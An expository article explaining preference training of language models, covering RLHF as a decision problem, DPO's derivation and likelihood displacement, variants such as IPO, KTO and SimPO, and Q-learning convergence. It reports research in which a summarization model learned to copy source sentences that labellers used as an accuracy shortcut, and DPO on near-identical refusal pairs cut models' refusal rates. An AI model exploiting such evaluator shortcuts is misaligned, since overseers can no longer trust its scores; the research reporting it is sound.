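# Training policies directly from preferences, compared with value-based reinforcement learning

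## Background: language generation as a decision problem, and what can be learned from preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons, in which a person or another AI model looks at two outputs and marks the better one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a scoring rule for most of what they want from a model, and because people are bad at giving scores directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent absolute numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks.

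A developer can use comparisons between outputs to change the model's probabilities directly, so that it writes outputs like the preferred ones more often. The developer can instead use the comparisons to estimate how much reward each possible action leads to, and have the model act on those estimates. Both approaches use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act from rewards.

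### A reply as a series of decisions

Suppose a user asks a model how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. The model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The *state* is everything the next choice can depend on, which here is the question plus the reply written so far. The *action* is the next token. The *policy*, π, is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an output or a step was, and the *trajectory* is the whole record from the question to the last token.

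Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmarks for multi-turn training, points out that text meets this condition only if the state includes all the earlier tokens. Unusually, choosing a token also fully determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added.

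The action does not have to be a token, however. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable training of language models, describes two common formulations, one that treats each token as an action and one that treats the whole response as a single action. Work on conversations and tool use adds a third, which treats each turn as an action.

| Action | State | What follows the action | When the reward usually comes |
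|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Prompt and reply so far | The token joins the text, with certainty | At the last token |
| A whole response | The prompt | The problem ends | At once |
| One turn | The interaction so far | A user or tool answers, often unpredictably | After some turns, or only at the end |

When the action is a whole response, the decision problem has a single step. This is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout and doesn't affect later pulls. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes conventional preference training as this kind of problem and contrasts it with the training of agents, where each action changes what the model faces next.

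When each action is a whole turn, what happens next also depends on an environment that the model does not control. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the full message history as the state and the agent's next message as the action. The outcome, perhaps a purchase or a resolved complaint, may be known only after the customer writes again. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the environment executes the model's complete response and returns an observation. Observations often reveal only part of the situation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the agent types "go south" and learns that it is in front of a garden, while the rest of the map stays hidden.

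Larger actions are made up of smaller ones. A command such as "go south" is a string of tokens, and the *Practitioner's Guide* assigns the turn's reward to the token that ends the command. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A method derived for whole responses therefore still changes the model's probabilities for individual tokens.

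### From comparisons to rewards

To get from "this reply is better" to a number, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring one output to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and r is the reward. Each output has a 50% chance of being preferred when their rewards are equal, and the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every output for the same prompt would not change them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward.

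For outputs made of several steps, the same formula compares sums of rewards. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies it to tokens, so the trajectory whose per-token rewards add up to more is more likely to be preferred. A single comparison therefore constrains only the totals and does not show which token or turn made the difference.

Real preferences do not always fit the model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that people's preferences can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. People also want different things. Preferences are noisy too, but this is less of a problem because the formula allows for it. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four short texts themselves, they agreed with one another only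 about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### The objective and its penalty

Training a model to collect as much reward as possible sounds like the natural next step, but it works badly when the reward is itself an estimate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a *reference policy*, a fixed model that is usually the one training starts from:

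$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The goal of training is to find the policy π that maximizes J, the average reward of the policy's outputs minus a penalty for each output that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does. The average difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to these outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, and β sets how large the penalty is.

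Raheja and Pochhi state the exact solution to this problem. The best policy's probability for each output is the reference probability times the exponential of r/β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the reference policy gives equal probability to two replies whose rewards differ by 1, the best policy favours the higher-reward reply by about 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, however small its lead.

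Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the outputs varied and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the learned reward is reliable. In their experiments on writing style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only the style. When they let the policy move further from its starting point, the measured reward rose and the writing became less natural.

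### Reward, value and policy

A reward describes what has happened. A *value* is a forecast. The value V of a state is the total reward to expect from there on if a given policy does the acting. The Q-value Q of an action in that state is the total to expect after taking that action first and then following the policy. Under the KL-penalised objective, the forecast also subtracts the penalties still to come. The *advantage* is the difference:

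$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In the basil plant example, ignoring the penalty, the model has written "Put it" and the next word is either "by" or "in". Replies that continue with "by" usually recommend a sunny window and have an average reward of 0.9. Replies that continue with "in" often recommend a dark cupboard and have an average reward of 0.3. If the policy picks "by" three times in four, the state has a value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The advantage of "by" is then 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15, and that of "in" is 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45.

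Training on long interactions often uses a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Ziegler and colleagues, whose model wrote one short text at a time, used no discount (γ = 1).

Three different things can now be learned, and discussions of preference training often run them together:

- **A reward model** estimates how good an output was. In the usual case it is a separate network that developers fit to comparisons of finished replies.
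- **A value function** estimates what will follow. It can put a number on the half-sentence "Put it", which has no quality of its own yet.
- **A policy** gives probabilities to actions. It need not contain any explicit estimate of how good they are.

Unlike a reward, a value depends on the policy. If further training makes the model stop recommending cupboards, the value of the partial reply "Put it" rises, while the reward for any particular finished reply stays the same. A value function therefore goes out of date when its policy changes.

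Rewards and Q-values are easy to confuse because they are equal when the action is a whole response, since nothing follows it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this equality fails when the actions are tokens. They also note that ordinary practice is odd, because developers fit the reward model as if a response were one action, then run reinforcement learning over tokens, with the reward given at the last one.

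### How the main methods divide the work

In the standard pipeline, as Raheja and Pochhi describe it, developers first train the model to imitate good demonstrations. They then fit a reward model to comparisons and train the policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the imitation-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues used an early version of this pipeline on the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, they trained a model whose text continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. For summarization they used 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. They suspected that this was partly because labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

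PPO is a policy-gradient method. The model writes some outputs, each output receives a reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of outputs that did better than a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The baseline is needed because rewards are noisy, and a reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that prompt. One baseline that takes little compute is the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. If two of four replies earn 1 and two earn 0, each success beats the average of the other three by 0.67 and each failure falls short by the same amount. These differences are called *group-relative advantages*. PPO commonly uses a *critic* instead, a second network that estimates values and can therefore provide an advantage for each token. PPO also limits how far one batch of data can change the policy.

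Q-learning learns Q by adjusting each estimate towards the reward received plus an estimate of the reward still to come, and then derives the policy from the result. Wolfe's *Policy Gradients* explains that in the textbook version, the optimal policy takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives better actions more probability, but not all of it. A PPO critic and a Q-function may both be neural networks that predict reward, but the critic only helps to train a separate policy, whereas in Q-learning the policy is derived from the Q-function itself.

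Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or a critic. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert stresses that DPO has the same KL-penalised objective as the standard pipeline. He also notes that DPO does learn a reward, contrary to a common misreading. This *implicit reward* is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of an output to the reference policy's.

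The methods also differ in the data they learn from. PPO learns mainly from *on-policy* data, which are outputs that the policy has just produced. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of output pairs, which are *off-policy* if an earlier or different model wrote them. Q-learning can also use off-policy data. Comparing two algorithms therefore often means comparing two kinds of data, and researchers have to separate these effects before attributing a difference in results to the algorithms.

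### Two meanings of "multiple turns"

The phrase "multi-turn training" can refer to the length of an interaction or of the training process. A *turn* is one exchange within an interaction, in which the model acts and a user or a tool responds. A *round* is one cycle of training, in which developers collect data and update the policy. The number of turns and the number of rounds are independent. For example, developers can spend twenty rounds training a model that writes only single replies, or train an agent in one round on logs of forty-turn conversations.

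Credit is hard to assign when a conversation has many turns. In the car-dealer task of *LMRL Gym*, the policy writes the seller's messages and the environment writes the buyer's. If the sale falls through after ten messages, the cause may be the opening price or the last reply, and we cannot tell which from the final outcome alone. The opening price also affects everything the buyer writes afterwards, so changing the policy's first message leads to conversations that its training data may not contain.

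Training over many rounds creates its own problem, because each update changes the outputs that people or reward models must judge next. A reward model fitted to the old policy's outputs may misjudge the new policy's. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed and retrained the reward model 19 times. On summaries of posts from the TL;DR dataset, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's outputs. On the simpler style tasks, the extra collection made no clear difference. Fresh comparisons keep the reward model current, but the car dealer still could not use them to find out which message lost the sale.

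## Direct preference optimization: how a preference becomes a change in the policy

The standard pipeline uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that scores best under a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip this search. Under the KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy for any reward, and it can be inverted to give a reward under which a given policy is best. Developers can therefore adjust the policy itself until the reward it implies fits the comparisons.

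### Deriving the loss

The starting point is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, which for a prompt x is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of the reweighted probabilities of all possible responses, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. Lambert works through the algebra that proves this is the optimum. It amounts to rewriting the objective for one prompt as

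$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

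$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. (The cancellation depends on the shared prompt, which is one reason why losses for whole conversations need more work.) What remains is the probability of the observed choice, written entirely in terms of the two policies. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimizing

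$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset. The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward.

The loss for each pair uses only four log-probabilities, one for each response under each policy. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities before training, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. The model does not have to generate any responses during training.

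Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, replacing a separate reward model with a ratio of probabilities does not restrict which rewards the method can learn. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they produce the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Every such family of rewards contains one that equals β times a log-ratio, the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

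### A worked example

Suppose that β = 1 and that only three responses to a prompt are possible.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | +0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The last column recovers the rewards, up to a constant, from the policies alone. Each log-ratio is log Z = 1.03 below the true reward, so the gaps between the responses are exactly 1, as they are in the true rewards.

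B has a higher reward than A, so a judge would usually prefer B. But B's probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, because C has an even higher reward. A preferred response can therefore lose probability even when training has worked perfectly.

### What one update does

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For one pair, that direction is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

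The bracket combines a push towards the preferred response with a push away from the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards, and it sets the pair's weight in the update. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are the same. It rises to 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2 and falls to 0.12 if it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

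The penalty strength β scales the whole update. It also scales the implicit rewards, so it determines how far the policy must move before the weight shrinks. A reward gap of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 2 when β = 1, but by 20 when β = 0.1.

The weight depends on how the policy ranks the pair, not on how strongly the judge preferred one response. A slight preference therefore has the same effect on training as a strong one unless developers include the strength of the preference in the training data, as in some variants of DPO.

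In the basic method, the reference policy generates both responses and people compare them. Developers who reuse a public dataset often lack the model that generated its responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommended that these developers first train a model to imitate the preferred responses, then use it as the reference policy. They reported that this method performed as well as PPO or better on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

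### What the loss leaves free

Suppose we have the same three responses and reference probabilities, but our only information is that a judge preferred A to B in one comparison. At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55, the log-ratio becomes −0.22 for A and −1.79 for B, so the gap is 1.57 and the loss falls to 0.19. The loss has fallen even though A has become less likely and C, which nobody judged, is now the most likely response.

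The probabilities 0.71, 0.09 and 0.20 give the same loss, because A is again eight times as likely as B. The loss does not favour this second result over the first, although most people would expect the second from "prefer A to B". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that the loss constrains only the margin between the two responses, not their absolute probabilities or how probability moves among other outputs.

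The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this kind of drift. It appears in the derivation, but Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces it only at the optimal solution, not during training. Reaching that solution requires comparisons that cover the possible responses, but a typical dataset has only two responses per prompt.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes this worry in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They considered a faulty version of the original problem that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. The same derivation leads from this version to the same DPO loss, so minimizing that loss solves the faulty problem as much as the intended one. In the faulty problem, if some unjudged response has a reward at least as high as the judged ones, the optimal policy cuts every judged response to at most 1/e,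 or 37%, of its reference probability. In the example, if all three rewards were equal and C was unjudged, the optimal probabilities for the faulty problem would be 0.18, 0.11 and, for C, 0.71. The theorem describes optimal solutions that the loss permits, so it does not show where a particular training run will end up.

### Why preferred responses lose probability in practice

Real training runs often lower the probability of preferred responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model, made 1,000 passes over the same 100 pairs, whereas ordinary training makes only a few passes over its data. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, which makes a typical preferred response about 10²⁶ times less likely. The rejected responses fell much further, from −259 to −437, so the gap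 grew from 12 to 129 and the loss kept falling.

In *From r to Q\**, the paper that reads a DPO-trained model as a Q-function, Rafailov and colleagues argued that some of this decline is unavoidable. If the responses come from the reference policy, their average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

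A KL divergence is positive whenever two policies differ, so this average starts at zero and must become negative once the policy changes. In the worked example, where the optimum was known, it is −0.33. The result applies to preferred responses only when developers build the reference policy by imitating those responses, as the DPO recipe recommends. Preferred responses are then roughly what the reference policy produces, so their log-probability has to fall on average. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined if an imitation phase came first. Without that phase, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and rewards for preferred responses stayed above zero.

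The argument explains why the decline happens, but not how large it is or which responses gain probability. It also cannot be the full explanation, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced the decline using a single prompt, one-token responses and no imitation phase. They named it *likelihood displacement*, and call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to answer "No" rather than "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

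Razin and colleagues trace this result to the way a language model scores tokens. The model summarizes the text so far in an internal vector, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. A token's score is the dot product of the two. Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". To see what can happen, suppose that token vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic it is. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The push is then (−0.5, −1), which changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. What the two responses have in common largely cancels out of the update, and the remainder can point towards an opposite meaning. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out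 the changes that training makes to the token vectors themselves.)

For longer responses, the same analysis gives a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors for the two texts. Razin and colleagues sorted preference pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups where the two responses in each pair were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar group. The number of differences between the texts themselves did not predict the decline. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also identifies spillover between responses with similar meanings as a possible cause.

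This can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The model already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training on these near-identical pairs reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse. The refusal rate of a second model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

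Another mechanism depends on how likely the rejected response already is. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have. The most likely of these gains the most, and unlikely ones can lose probability even though they appeared in no comparison. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), it lowers the probability of every response except the most likely one.

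DPO often improves a model's writing even while it makes the preferred responses less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, based on the individual tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After DPO, the log-ratio of most tokens lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the worst token in a response was typically near −10, or about 22,000 times less likely than before. A few such tokens can sharply lower the probability of a whole response while the model's handling of the rest barely changes. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, given how well DPO has worked there. The total probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor measure of quality, and what matters is which outputs become more likely in their place.

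### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an imitation term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Adding it stopped the refusal rate from falling in the refusal experiment. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that in a length-normalised form of DPO with such a term, the decline in the likelihood of preferred responses largely disappears. Performance on tasks outside the training data still gets worse, so falling likelihood cannot be the only reason preference training damages other abilities.

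Im and colleagues proposed a penalty that leaves the preferred response free to rise or fall but holds the total probability of the pair near its starting value:

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x) + \bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mean that each probability is averaged geometrically per token, which is done because the raw probabilities of long texts are tiny and depend heavily on length. λ controls the strength of the penalty. In the three-response example, keeping the total for A and B at 0.8 would rule out probabilities of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55 but allow 0.71, 0.09 and 0.20.

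They compared the remedies on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and win rates are corrected to remove the advantage of long answers. The table gives win rates in percent, with the average change in points on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning in brackets.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | DPO with imitation term | DPO with total-probability penalty |
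|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 (−2.8) | 20.1 (+3.9) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 (−3.3) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 25.0 (+3.0) |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 (−1.6) | 2.7 (−4.9) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

The penalty improved on plain DPO in both respects for all three models, although it raised win rates only modestly. With the imitation term, Mistral did well on the knowledge tests, but the other two models did badly on answer quality. The fall to 4.1% is so large that the chosen settings may be partly responsible.

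Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty in the original objective instead. Their theorem predicts displacement because the function that defines the KL penalty, t log t, is lowest when a response has 1/e of its reference probability. They replaced it with ½(log t)², which is lowest when the probability has not changed. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each response has its own β, which grows as the response loses probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize posts and measured how often a judge preferred its summaries to the starting model's. With DPO, the win rate was 51.8% after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO, it stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. SquaredPO protected the model from overtraining, but neither method improved it much.

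Other remedies change the data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, which raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. The benefit disappeared when they kept more than 15%. But this filtering discards most of the dataset, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that near-identical pairs still carry useful information. Its method handles those pairs separately, searching for small parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

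Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, focus on the early tokens of a response, which influence everything after them. The implicit reward gives every token the same weight, so the later tokens of a long response can outweigh the early ones. To address this, they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. With DPO, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Mistral-based 7B model from 12.9% to 24.7%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively, the corrected rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the score on a harder test, Arena-Hard, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The model's answers also became about a fifth shorter, so the length correction accounts for at least part of the apparent gain. None of the models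 used to test these remedies had more than 9 billion parameters.

### Three variants and the premises they drop

**Identity preference optimization (IPO)** drops the Bradley–Terry model. If every judge prefers A to B, that model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by driving B towards zero, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response from a fixed policy, which can never exceed 1. The loss is

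$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The target of 1/(2β) comes from the gap between two win rates. If A is always preferred to B, the fixed policy picks each equally often, and a tie counts as half a win, then A wins 75% of the time against a response drawn from that policy and B wins 25%. The gap is 0.5, and dividing it by β gives the target. Once the log-ratios differ by that amount, increasing the difference raises the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an artificial single-step problem in which DPO overfits and IPO does not. However, IPO still constrains only the difference between the log-ratios, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with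 it too.

**Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO)** drops the need for pairs. Each example is a single response that someone has marked as good or bad, which is the kind of data a thumbs-up button produces. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the general form of the loss, in which h measures how satisfactory the response's implicit reward is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1 - h(x,y))\big], \qquad h = \begin{cases}\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - z) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \sigma(z - \hat r(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

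The threshold z is β times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy, and w sets the relative importance of good and bad examples. The design follows Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss compares each response with the threshold separately, so it rises when a good response loses probability and z stays the same. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO avoids displacement in practice.

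**Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** drops the reference policy. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the preferred response has to win by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by it prevents a response from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. SimPO uses no reference model, which saves memory and computation, but its loss has no penalty for moving away from a starting model, so β no longer sets the strength of that penalty. In Im and colleagues' experiments, SimPO had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (26.7% against 21.7%) and a lower one on OLMo-7B-SFT (5.2% against 9.0%).

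## Q-learning: how values are learned, and when the learning converges

DPO learns from judgements of finished responses, whereas Q-learning estimates Q-values from *transitions* and derives its policy from those estimates. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The reward can come from a reward model or from an outcome that a program can check, such as a completed sale.

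### The Bellman equation and the update

The optimal Q-value, Q\*, is the total reward to expect from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. These values have to agree from one step to the next. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. This is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

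Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and the average covers everything that could follow action a. (With a KL penalty, a smoothed maximum replaces the max.)

The equation doesn't give Q\* directly, because Q\* appears on both sides. Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and uses each transition to reduce the disagreement between the two sides:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

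The bracketed term is the *target*, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Q-learning bootstraps, meaning that its target contains another estimate. The target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, regardless of which action the policy that collected the data took there, so Q-learning can use off-policy data.

Suppose a task begins in a start state with two actions. Action b ends the task at once with a reward of 0.5. Action a gives no reward and leads to a middle state, where the best action ends the task with a reward of 1. All estimates begin at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discount. The table shows what happens if the learner repeatedly takes a and then the best action, updating after each step.

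| Pass | Target for Q(start, a) | New Q(start, a) | New Q(middle, best action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first pass, the estimate for a doesn't change, because the learner has not yet found the reward in the middle state. The reward then affects estimates one step further back on each pass, and the estimate for a exceeds b's true value of 0.5 only on the fourth. With updates in this order, a reward at the end of a 100-step path would take 100 passes to affect the estimate for the first step. Updating the steps in reverse order would reduce this to one pass. Another remedy is a multi-step target, which adds up several observed rewards before it uses an estimate.

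The example also shows why Q-learning has to explore. After one try of each action, the estimates are 0 for a and 0.25 for b. A learner that always took the action with the higher estimate would choose b from then on and never correct its estimate for a, which is worth twice as much as b.

### Why the estimates converge in a table

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1 under these conditions:

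- There are finitely many states and actions, and each state–action pair has its own entry in a table.
- Rewards are bounded, and either the discount factor is below 1 or every path is sure to end.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

In the last condition, the infinite sum of learning rates lets an estimate recover from any starting error, and the finite sum of their squares makes the updates shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. The constant rate of 0.5 in the example fails the second, and it worked only because nothing in that task was random.

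The theorem puts few restrictions on where the data come from. Watkins and Dayan point out that a transition need not begin where the last one ended, so shuffled old records will do if they cover every state-action pair. They also argue that infinitely many visits to each pair are necessary, because no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with fewer.

The usual explanation for convergence is that the right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines a *contraction*, an operation that brings any two tables of estimates closer together. Suppose that two tables differ by at most 10 in any entry and γ is 0.9. If we replace every entry in both tables with its Bellman target, the rewards cancel out when we compare the tables. The best next-action values differ by at most 10, because changing each entry by at most 10 changes the maximum by at most 10. Multiplying by γ reduces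 this difference to at most 9. If one of the tables is Q\*, the operation leaves it unchanged, so each application shrinks the other table's largest error by at least a tenth. After 44 applications, less than 1% of that error remains. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) uses the same property to show that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

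Q-learning cannot apply this operation exactly, because the probabilities of the possible next states are unknown. In *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) showed that it applies a noisy version, one table entry at a time. For any given table, the target from a single transition is correct on average, so the noise averages out while the contraction moves the estimates towards Q\*.

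Watkins and Dayan had used a different argument. They imagined writing every transition on a card and defined an artificial decision problem by drawing cards from the deck. The current Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal values for this artificial problem, which approaches the real one as the deck grows.

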